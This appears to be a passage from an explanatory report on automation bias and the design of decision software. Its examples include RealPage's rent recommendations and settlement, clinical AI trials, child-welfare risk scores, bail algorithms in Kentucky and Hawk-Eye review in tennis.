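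RealPage's statement also said that customers "always have 100% discretion to accept or reject software price recommendations" and that it never punishes them for refusing. According to the complaint, too, managers could refuse, so the dispute is about how much trouble refusing caused them. In a press release carried by SalesTechStar, *RealPage Reaches Settlement with U.S. Department of Justice Regarding Revenue Management Software*, the company's lawyer defended its use of landlords' private data, arguing that tenants typically pay less than the advertised rent, so using the actual figures led to lower rents and fewer empty flats.

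### The settlement

RealPage and the federal government filed a proposed settlement in November 2025. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) mostly restricts the use of competitors' private data, but it also covers several of the features that encouraged managers to accept the software's recommendations.

| Feature described in the complaint | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
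| Extra work and escalation for refusals | RealPage may not prohibit, discourage or impede overrides, but landlords may keep records about them |
| Auto-accept with default limits | Each user must set the limits individually |
| Pressure to accept | RealPage may not offer clients incentives to accept, or give its staff incentives to seek acceptance |
| A firm lower limit and a loose upper one | Users must be able to let recommendations go as far below the market range as above it |
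| The governor | Limits on increases and decreases must be equal, and the user chooses them |
| Revenue protection | The software may not reduce the target number of leases, except by rounding |

The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that equal limits are meant to let renters benefit when the market falls. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years, which may be extended by 18 months. The monitor can interview staff, inspect the software's code and report to the government each year. RealPage's compliance officer must also audit the features. The settlement lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four.

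Much of the morning routine could continue under these terms. The rules on software features do not mention bulk acceptance or leasing agents' commissions. Landlords can apparently still ask for written reasons for refusals, and RealPage's advisors can still discuss rents with individual clients. Outsiders may also find it hard to learn whether managers now override more often, because the terms keep the monitor's reports confidential except in legal proceedings or where the law requires disclosure.

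The government had alleged that RealPage's recommendations raise market prices even when landlords do not accept them. In its public comment, the American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026), which campaigns for stronger competition policy, questioned how limits on software features would prevent that. The Department of Justice considered eight comments and stood by the settlement in its *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2026). According to Bisnow's *RealPage Strikes Landmark Deal With Federal Government To Settle Antitrust Claims*, RealPage had told clients to expect only "limited product adjustments", most of them in line with what it already did.

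A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement contains no admission of wrongdoing. The North Carolina attorney general's office told WSOC-TV, a Charlotte television station, that the state's own case was continuing. RealPage has argued that the federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over, and a group of states has asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

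Renters had also brought class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reported in November that a federal court in Tennessee had approved settlements of nearly $360 million in that litigation. The settlements did not require a court to decide how much the software's design changed what managers charged.

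### Defaults, friction and interruption in other systems

An insurer could use similar methods on the nurse who decides how many days of rehabilitation to fund. A default is the option that takes effect if the user changes nothing, such as 14 days already entered on a form. Friction is extra work attached to one choice, such as a box the nurse must fill in to approve 16 days. An interruption stops the user mid-task, as Practice Fusion's pain alert did when it opened a menu of treatments. A default or an extra form gives little information about the patient, so it works mainly through effort, inattention and worry about what a supervisor will think.

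The RealPage case doesn't separate the effects of each method, because managers faced bulk acceptance, written reasons and escalation together. Some design changes may have little effect, as when Salvi and colleagues moved sponsored books to the front of a chatbot's list. But those readers were choosing a single book for themselves, and a manager with a dozen rents to settle before 9:30 may be more inclined to take the easy option.

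Extra work can also protect people. Hospital software might reasonably require a doctor to give a reason before prescribing a drug to which the patient is allergic, because a mistake could kill the patient. Managers using RealPage's software had to explain rejecting a recommended rent, whether or not the rejection could do any harm, but never had to explain accepting one. A fairer design would also require reasons for a random sample of acceptances and let managers keep all of the previous day's rents with one click.

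## When people follow bad advice and when they refuse good advice

RealPage's software made refusing a recommendation harder than accepting it, but people also follow wrong advice when refusing is just as easy. At other times they refuse advice that would have prevented a mistake. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which doctors diagnose or treat invented patients. Some comes from real decisions in child protection and the courts.

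Relying on software can lead to an error of commission, such as a doctor giving a dangerous dose that the software recommended, or an error of omission, such as a radiologist overlooking a tumour that the software did not mark. Errors of omission are probably harder to catch, because nothing on the screen gives the radiologist a reason to be suspicious, but most experiments test errors of commission.

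### How advice changes a judgement

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. People who saw it stop at 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%. The number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question, but a recommendation of 14 days of rehabilitation does contain some information, so a nurse has good reason to give it some weight. However, a nurse who reads it before opening the file may start from 14, look for reasons to add days, and end up closer to 14 than the evidence justifies.

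Advice also affects which evidence people gather. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive, but the drug's effect was the same in both groups. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

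| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 68 | 47 | 0 |

The label had a large effect on treatment in both experiments (Cohen's d of about 0.9; 0.8 is large by convention) and a somewhat smaller effect on the ratings (about 0.7).

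The physicians' own choices help explain why the false belief survived. In the second experiment, the average physician gave the useless drug to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and would have seen about 16 of them recover. Of the roughly seven untreated patients, about five recovered. The recovery rate was the same with and without the drug, but a physician who remembered 16 successes and had few untreated patients for comparison could easily conclude that the drug worked. Physicians who used the drug more often did rate it higher, although this correlation doesn't prove the explanation.

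Following the label was also more reasonable than it looks, as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease. The effect may not be specific to AI, since the same researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public without attributing the classification to an AI.

Someone short of time may skip the evidence and rely on the system's track record. If a system is wrong about 5% of files and a thorough check takes ten minutes, a nurse who checks every file will spend 200 minutes for each mistake found. If the error rate falls to 1%, each mistake takes 1,000 minutes to find. The nurse may be right to spend that time on something else, but the few remaining mistakes are then more likely to get through.

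### Doctors with faulty advice

Training people to use AI does not prevent these errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

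Physicians who received sound advice on all six cases scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received faulty advice on three of the six scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the faulty advice affected scores only on the three cases where it was given, it lowered them by about 28 points on those cases.

Every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether faulty advice is worse than none. Other research suggests that faulty advice is worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them less accurate than working unaided.

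The same feature of a system can have good and bad effects. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a language model that cites medical sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the model's answer and sources and could change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

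The physicians also judged whether each cited source supported the model's answer. When the model was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% of the time if they did not. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the model's answer and in 8 of 23 cases if they did. The numbers are small, and some questions may have made the wrong answer look plausible whatever the model cited. Still, physicians seem to have been more willing to accept an answer when they thought a source supported it, whether the answer was right or wrong, which is a problem when the source only appears to support it.

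Doctors in a more realistic setting caught most of the unsafe advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the doctors chose drug and fluid doses, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI, and chose again. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe.

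The researchers asked whether the doctors would stop each recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe doses in the study's abstract is 92% because it also counts cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Some doctors may therefore have rejected a dangerous dose and still moved their own prescription toward it.

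Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors and recorded where they looked. These doctors looked at the AI's screen about 37% more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, but no more at the patient's chart or monitor. They seem to have recognised the bad advice from what they already knew about the patient.

These doctors had advantages that doctors on a real ward may not have. They were under no time pressure, had chosen a dose before seeing the advice, and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and a recommendation only slightly too high would have been much harder to spot.

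Counts of wrong answers that match the advice can overstate a system's influence, just as acceptance rates can. In a randomised trial of software for diagnosing lung tissue, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and that the pathologists' diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong, and the other 12 had gone from right to wrong. Counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate it almost eightfold.

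Research in working clinics has also failed to find wholesale copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. Such a test is better at detecting pasted chatbot text than at detecting a few altered diagnoses.

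### Call workers who corrected the score

Researchers got a rare look at how professionals handle wrong scores in real cases because of a software fault in Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, workers on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the system also shows a mandatory flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For some time after the launch, the fault caused the system to read certain facts about families as zero, so some scores were wrong.

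In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova first checked whether the tool had changed workers' decisions. After its launch, workers sent 77% of the cases that deserved the flag for investigation, up from 65% before. They sent 49% of the other cases, down from 61%.

However, the workers did not follow the wrong scores blindly, and they largely avoided errors of omission. The 2020 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that, among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the displayed one, compared with about 30% of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases that they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified. Workers also investigated cases that deserved the mandatory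 flag at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared.

Workers may have done less well when the system wrongly showed the flag. They investigated those cases more often than similar ones without it, and the investigations were less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 such cases, too few for a firm conclusion. Workers also needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the flag, so they may have gone along with it to avoid the trouble.

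The workers could see the correct records in another system, and many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The fault turned facts from the county's records to zero, so it probably lowered scores most for families with a long history in those records. Workers could probably also recognise those families' risk easily. More people might have trusted the wrong scores if the errors had been less visible.

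A later experiment suggests that a score can help people even when they don't follow it closely. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in which some child-protection workers had access to an algorithm when choosing which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21% with the algorithm. Workers moved investigations toward children at greater risk but did not simply follow the predictions. Notes from their discussions suggest the algorithm led them to pay attention to other information in the case.

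### Judges who overrode good advice

Most bail judges in another study would have done better to override an algorithm's recommendations less often. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined judges in an American city who often departed from the recommendations. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it by comparing judges. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

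The better judges appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they were less likely to overreact to very striking events. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, points out that the study included only 62 judges. The successful 10% is therefore about six people, too few to say much about what makes a judge good at overriding the algorithm.

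People may also refuse good advice because they have seen the system fail. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a system's forecasts after an error even if it still outperforms the human alternative. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes research on this tendency and cites an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations than on its more accurate ones.

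Overriding a system's advice is poor evidence that someone is judging independently, let alone well. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80, and two officials each override it 20 times. The first overrides exactly the 20 wrong recommendations and gets all 100 cases right. The second overrides at random, which on average corrects four wrong answers and makes 16 right answers wrong, leaving 68 cases right. Both officials have an override rate of 20%, but the second would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

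The value of an override depends on whether the person has relevant information that the system lacks, and uses it well. The call workers had accurate records when the score was calculated from false zeros. Most of the judges apparently had no information that would improve on the algorithm, or gave too much weight to what they had. Banning overrides would have improved most of those judges' decisions, but it would also have stopped the best judges from improving on the algorithm and removed the protection against faults like the one in Allegheny County.

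*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) found that parolees reoffended less when officers overrode an algorithm's recommendation and moved them to stricter supervision. But stricter supervision might reduce reoffending among almost any group of parolees, so the finding does not by itself show that the officers chose the right people.

### Loss of skill

People can correct a system only while they can still do the task without it. The most discussed evidence that this ability fades comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight such growths on the screen. The researchers looked only at examinations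 performed without the AI. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after.

The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but loss of skill is only one explanation. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Detection with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also lower than before its introduction, which suggests that the workload or the mix of patients had changed too. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. Doctors used to having growths highlighted might instead watch the screen less closely on days without the AI, a habit that could be easier to reverse. A stronger test would compare these centres with similar ones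 that had not yet introduced AI.

Other researchers think the danger develops more slowly. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (2026) cites a review warning that as doctors rely more on such systems, they could gradually get fewer chances to practise diagnosis. New staff may have a bigger problem, because they may never learn the skill. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether call workers hired after the risk tool arrived would be as good at correcting its mistakes as those who had learned the job without it.

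### What predicts misplaced reliance

Time pressure and difficult checks both make people more likely to defer to a system. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites research in which people relied more on algorithms when they had to decide quickly. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions reports. They caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. An insurance nurse would probably catch a wrong date of birth more often than a subtle misreading of the coverage policy.

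Extra work had a more mixed effect. Reviewers who had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong made fewer corrections and missed more errors. But they also changed fewer figures that were already right, and their overall accuracy hardly differed from that of the other reviewers.

Experience only partly protects people from following bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. In the intensive-care simulation, junior doctors stopped unsafe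 doses about as often as senior ones but asked for a second opinion far more often (70% against 28%), so access to a senior colleague may partly make up for inexperience.

The evidence conflicts on whether people's attitudes to AI affect how they use its advice. Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. But the physicians in the false-label experiment used the label about equally, whatever they thought of AI in general or of that system's reliability.

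Feedback helps only if it allows a useful comparison. Those physicians learned the result of every decision and still believed the labels, partly because they had treated too few patients in one group and left too few untreated in the other. A bail judge may hear that a released defendant committed a crime, but can never learn whether a jailed defendant would have committed one. An insurance nurse who never hears what happened to patients after they went home has even less to learn from.

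Knowing how often a system is wrong can help a person decide how much checking to do, but an average doesn't show which cases to check. In the trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating based on assessments by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw the average and the ratings together, the trial does not show how much the average would have helped on its own.

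## How a recommendation changes the cost of being wrong

Accuracy ratings help people who misjudge how far to trust a system, but they are less useful to a judge who has estimated a defendant's risk correctly and is worried about being wrong. Advice to detain can make that judge stricter, because a release that goes wrong then has worse consequences for the judge. Advice to release can make the judge more lenient, because some of the blame for a mistake falls on whoever designed the recommendation.

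### A worked example

Albright sets out this idea as a model of bail decisions. A judge can release a defendant before trial without asking for money, or set money bail, which keeps defendants who cannot pay in jail. In the model, judges care only about damage to their reputation. Releasing a defendant does damage if the defendant then misses court or is arrested again, which Albright calls misconduct. The judge releases the defendant when

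chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct to the judge < expected cost of detention

Suppose detaining a defendant does an expected 1.5 points of damage to the judge's reputation. If the judge releases the defendant, who then commits misconduct, the damage is 10 points if there was no recommendation, 6 if the recommendation was to release, and 14 if it was to set money bail.

| Risk of misconduct | Recommendation | Cost of misconduct | Expected cost of release | Decision |
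|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 10 | 2.0 | Money bail |
| 20% | Release | 6 | 1.2 | Release |
| 12% | None | 10 | 1.2 | Release |
| 12% | Money bail | 14 | 1.68 | Money bail |

The judge releases a defendant whose risk of misconduct is below 1.5 divided by the cost of misconduct. This threshold is 15% without a recommendation, 25% with a lenient one and about 11% with a harsh one. In all three situations, the judge releases a defendant with a 5% risk and detains one with a 40% risk, so the recommendation matters only for defendants whose risk is between about 11% and 25%.

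McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that judges may set money bail more often than is good for society, because only their lenient mistakes are visible. A lenient recommendation could offset some of that caution.

Albright gives anecdotes of both effects. After New York changed its bail laws, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A binding law, however, gives a judge more cover than a recommendation does. In Milwaukee, after a defendant out on low bail killed six people, the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the defendant's risk assessment.

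### Bail in Kentucky

Recommendations usually come with new predictions, which makes it hard to measure the effect of the recommendation alone. Kentucky is an exception because its judges could already learn a defendant's risk level before the state added any recommendation.

Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court employee described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge decided on bail in a few minutes. The employee had also scored the defendant from 0 to 24 on a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points. Judges heard whether the score was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), but not the exact number.

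In June 2011 a state law meant to shrink the jail population began recommending release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. A judge who disagreed only had to give the employee a short reason, such as "flight risk".

The legislature was asking judges for a large change. About 90% of cases qualified for the lenient recommendation, but judges had been releasing defendants without money bail in only 32% of cases. A cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing.

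This law should have had little effect if recommendations only inform judges, because the judges already had the risk levels. If recommendations reduce the consequences judges face for lenient mistakes, releases should have risen for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk ones. Albright tested these predictions on more than 130,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013.

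The first test compared the change in releases without money in low-risk and moderate-risk cases, which came with a recommendation, with the change in high-risk cases, which did not. The high-risk cases show whether judges were becoming more lenient over the same months for some other reason. Releases without money rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, in the cases with a recommendation and hardly changed in the high-risk cases. The main weakness is that Albright could use less than three months of data from before the law, because Kentucky had revised the checklist in March 2011.

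The second test included only defendants close to the cut-off. Defendants with 13 points were barely less risky than those with 14, but only those with 13 got a recommendation. Those with 14 were also labelled "high" and were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright corrected for them by subtracting the gap between the two groups before the law from the gap after it.

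| Gap in releases without money (percentage points) | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the line between moderate and high, compared with just above | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Just below the line between low and moderate, compared with just above | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Judges released only 16% of defendants with 14 points without money, so a rise of 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

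The law also required court employees to mention the risk level, which they had previously been free to leave out, and this could have inflated the figure. Defendants on both sides of the line between low and moderate risk got the same recommendation, so the gap between them helps show how much this requirement mattered. That gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the estimated effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

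Older accounts of the study give a higher number. The March 2024 version reported a 50% increase, based on a gap of 7.6 points, and McKay's article repeats the 50% figure. Another version reported 40%. The April 2025 version re-estimated the gaps at the cut-off, which reduced the 7.6-point gap to 6.2 points. Its headline range also includes an allowance for judges who had not been hearing the risk levels. The 2024 version made a similar allowance but left it out of the headline figure.

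In a further check on people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, releases without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. A judge hardly needs a checklist to see that such a defendant is low risk, so hearing the risk level should make little difference.

### Unequal effects by race

In Kentucky, a shared recommendation led judges to treat similar defendants less alike. Before the law, judges had released Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores at similar rates. According to the 2024 version of Albright's study, the recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

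Black defendants had higher scores on average, so there would have been a gap of 3.3 points across all cases even if every judge had followed every recommendation. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the unequal effect came from differences between judges. When Albright let the response to the law vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by about 75% and was no longer statistically significant. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, while in a few counties more than 30% were. Judges who saw a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, by about 4 points for every 10-point difference in that share.

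Albright suggests that judges, who have to win elections, may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political cover in more racially mixed places. But the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for whether a county was rural, so city judges may have responded less for reasons unrelated to race. Whichever explanation is right, Black defendants benefited less from the law. The 2025 version leaves out the analysis by race.

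### Inferring motives from decisions

Court records show what the judges decided but not why. Fear of blame fits the results well, but at least three other explanations fit some of them.

Judges may have treated the recommendation as evidence about risk. They were told that a defendant was a "moderate" risk but not what percentage that meant, so they could have inferred from a law recommending release for moderate-risk defendants that these defendants were less dangerous than they had assumed. This would not easily explain the rise among people with no risk factors, whom judges already knew to be low risk.

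Judges may also have accepted that an elected legislature is entitled to decide how cautious they should be about bail. They would then have released more people even if nobody would have blamed them for a mistake. Some may also have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing, although a reason took only a few words.

The abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website describes the results only as "consistent with" recommendations changing the cost of certain decisions. A more direct test would compare judges who face different amounts of blame for the same mistake, such as judges just before and just after an election.

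### When advice does more harm than silence

If fear of blame had made Kentucky's judges too harsh, the recommendation may have improved their decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess instead assume that the judge already weighs each kind of mistake as the public would. Under that assumption, giving extra weight to mistakes made against the recommendation can only make decisions worse.

Institutions could make it worse to be wrong after rejecting a recommendation. A doctor whose patient is harmed may have to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, and a manager who hired someone against a test's advice will find a bad hire harder to explain. The reason could also be psychological. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and they judge both against a reference point. If the recommended action becomes that reference point, a mistake that the advice would have prevented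 feels worse than any other. Doctors might then defer too much even in a hospital that never punished them for departing from advice.

In the model, the judge and the system each know something the other does not, and the extra cost of being wrong makes the judge rely less on their own knowledge.

Advice can even be worse than none. In the earlier example, a needless detention has a cost of 1, a release that goes wrong has a cost of 4, and going against advice adds 5 to the cost of a bad release. With these costs, the judge detains defendants whose risk is above 20% without advice, or above 10% after advice to detain. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 15% risk, given what the judge heard in court. Without advice, the judge releases all 100. Fifteen of the releases go wrong, for a total harm of 15 × 4 = 60.

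Now a system recommends detention for 40 of them. Its records add little to what the judge knows, so the risk for those 40 rises only to 16%. That is still below 20% but above 10%, so the judge detains all 40. On average, 33.6 of those detentions are needless. Of the 60 people released, an average of 8.6 commit misconduct, which adds 34.4 to the harm. The total is 68, so the public would have been better off without the system, even though its recommendations contained some information.

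The problem is worst in hard cases, because a judge who is certain about a defendant doesn't expect to make a mistake and so has no reason to fear the added consequences of one.

McLaughlin and Spiess also show that good advice can differ from the decision the system would make alone. In their simplest example, the judge and the system each have a score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A released defendant commits misconduct whenever the two scores add up to 1 or more. With costs of 1 and 4, a system that decided alone should detain anyone it scored above 0.2. If it used the same cut-off for its advice, it would recommend detention in 80% of cases, and the judge would learn little from most of its recommendations. It does better to recommend detention only above 0.5. These are the results when the judge pays no extra cost and understands how the system chooses its advice:

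| Advice the judge receives | Average harm per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Detain above 0.2, otherwise release | 27 |
| Detain above 0.5, otherwise release | 20 |
| Release below a third, detain above two thirds, no recommendation in between | 13 |

Adding the extra penalty of 5 raises the best single cut-off only slightly, from 0.5 to about 0.52. In this example, the system's information is so useful that giving the judge less of it would do more harm than the judge's fear of going against its recommendation.

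When a system answers "don't know," the judge remains free to choose and also learns that the system classified the case as borderline. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a system with this option can always be designed so that the judge does at least as well as either the judge or the system would alone.

When the judge sees the system's full risk score, a separate recommendation adds no information, and in this model leaving it out is better. But a high score alone can put the same pressure on a doctor to order a test as a recommendation would. The system could then hide scores close to the cut-off. This is worthwhile only if the hidden scores are weak evidence of which choice is right and the doctor has useful information that they would otherwise disregard under pressure.

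Hiding a score also works only if the doctor feels free to choose either way. If a supervisor could look up the score after a bad outcome and ask why the doctor had not ordered a test, the pressure would return.

By this reasoning, Kentucky might have done better to give its judges fuller risk information and no recommendations. That depends on how well the judges weighed mistakes before they received recommendations. A legislature that thinks judges jail too many people may want to change the consequences judges face for a lenient mistake. An insurer could use the same method in its own interest. If its system recommends 14 days of rehabilitation, a nurse who refuses to pay for 20 has some protection from blame when the patient gets worse at home.

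### Tennis officials under review

In tennis, researchers could study the consequences of mistakes separately from the effects of advice, because officials call a ball in or out before they see the machine's result. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a call and have Hawk-Eye check it. Hawk-Eye is a camera system that works out where the ball landed with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. A screen showed the result to the whole stadium, and wrong calls were overturned.

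Wrongly calling a ball in has different consequences for tennis officials than wrongly calling it out. If they call a ball in during a rally and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the challenger wins the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument.

In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024, updated November 2026), Almog, Gauriot and colleagues compared 109 men's singles matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye had recorded the ball in both sets of matches, so the researchers could check every call against the same standard.

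With challenges in place, officials called close balls "in" more often. The share of balls they wrongly called "in" was 8.6 percentage points higher among those that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, and the share they wrongly called "out" was 4.1 points lower among those that landed up to 20 millimetres inside it. Officials seem to have accepted more wrong "in" calls to avoid wrong "out" calls, which caused them more trouble.

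The officials do not seem to have become careless when a machine could correct them. For balls within 100 millimetres of the line, the overall error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower when calls could be challenged, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, so other changes could have contributed. The shift was still sizeable, though less certain, when the analysis included only events observed both with and without challenges. Within a match, officials also tended to avoid repeating the same kind of mistake after a public reversal, especially a wrong "out" call. Some of this may have been learning from the reversal instead of a wish to avoid trouble. The study cannot show whether officials would have reacted differently to a human reviewer.

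Almog and colleagues calculated how the change in officials' calls affects what such a system is worth to an organisation. If both kinds of uncorrected mistake do equal harm and fixing mistakes costs nothing, the change justifies spending about 32% more on the system than a calculation that ignores it would. But if a wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, the change makes the system less valuable.

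An insurer that reviewed only its nurses' generous decisions could get a similar result. Nurses would become less likely to approve too many days and more likely to approve too few. Their judgement would appear to improve because supervisors would overturn fewer approvals, but the figures would not include the patients who went home too early.

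## How targets, appraisals and pay reward agreement with the system

An insurer can make the system's advice a standard for its nurses' work, which pressures them more directly than selective review does. The software records each decision beside the recommendation, and managers decide how far the two may differ. Staff have to explain larger gaps, and their record counts in appraisals that affect pay or job security. RealPage's advisors used part of this method when they took disputed rents to the property manager's superiors. NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, allegedly went further by making it a personal performance goal for staff to stay close to the tool's estimates.

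### Why staff keep quiet

Suppose a nurse is responsible for ten patients, and the system predicts that each will need ten days of rehabilitation. The employer's target allows them 101 days in total, 1% more than predicted. One patient then catches pneumonia and needs five extra days. If the nurse obtains all five, the other nine patients' stays must be shortened by a total of four days, or the nurse will miss the target.

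The nurse may also need a doctor to agree to the extra days. Asking is then worthwhile for the nurse only if

chance that the request succeeds × value of success to the nurse > cost of asking

A nurse who asks reviewers for more time for a patient might face a supervisor's questions or a worse appraisal. If the nurse values success at 10 points and the penalty for asking at 2, the nurse should ask whenever the chance of success is above 20%. A nurse whose reviewers grant half of such requests will therefore ask, while one whose reviewers grant one in ten will not, even if both are equally sure that the patient needs more time.

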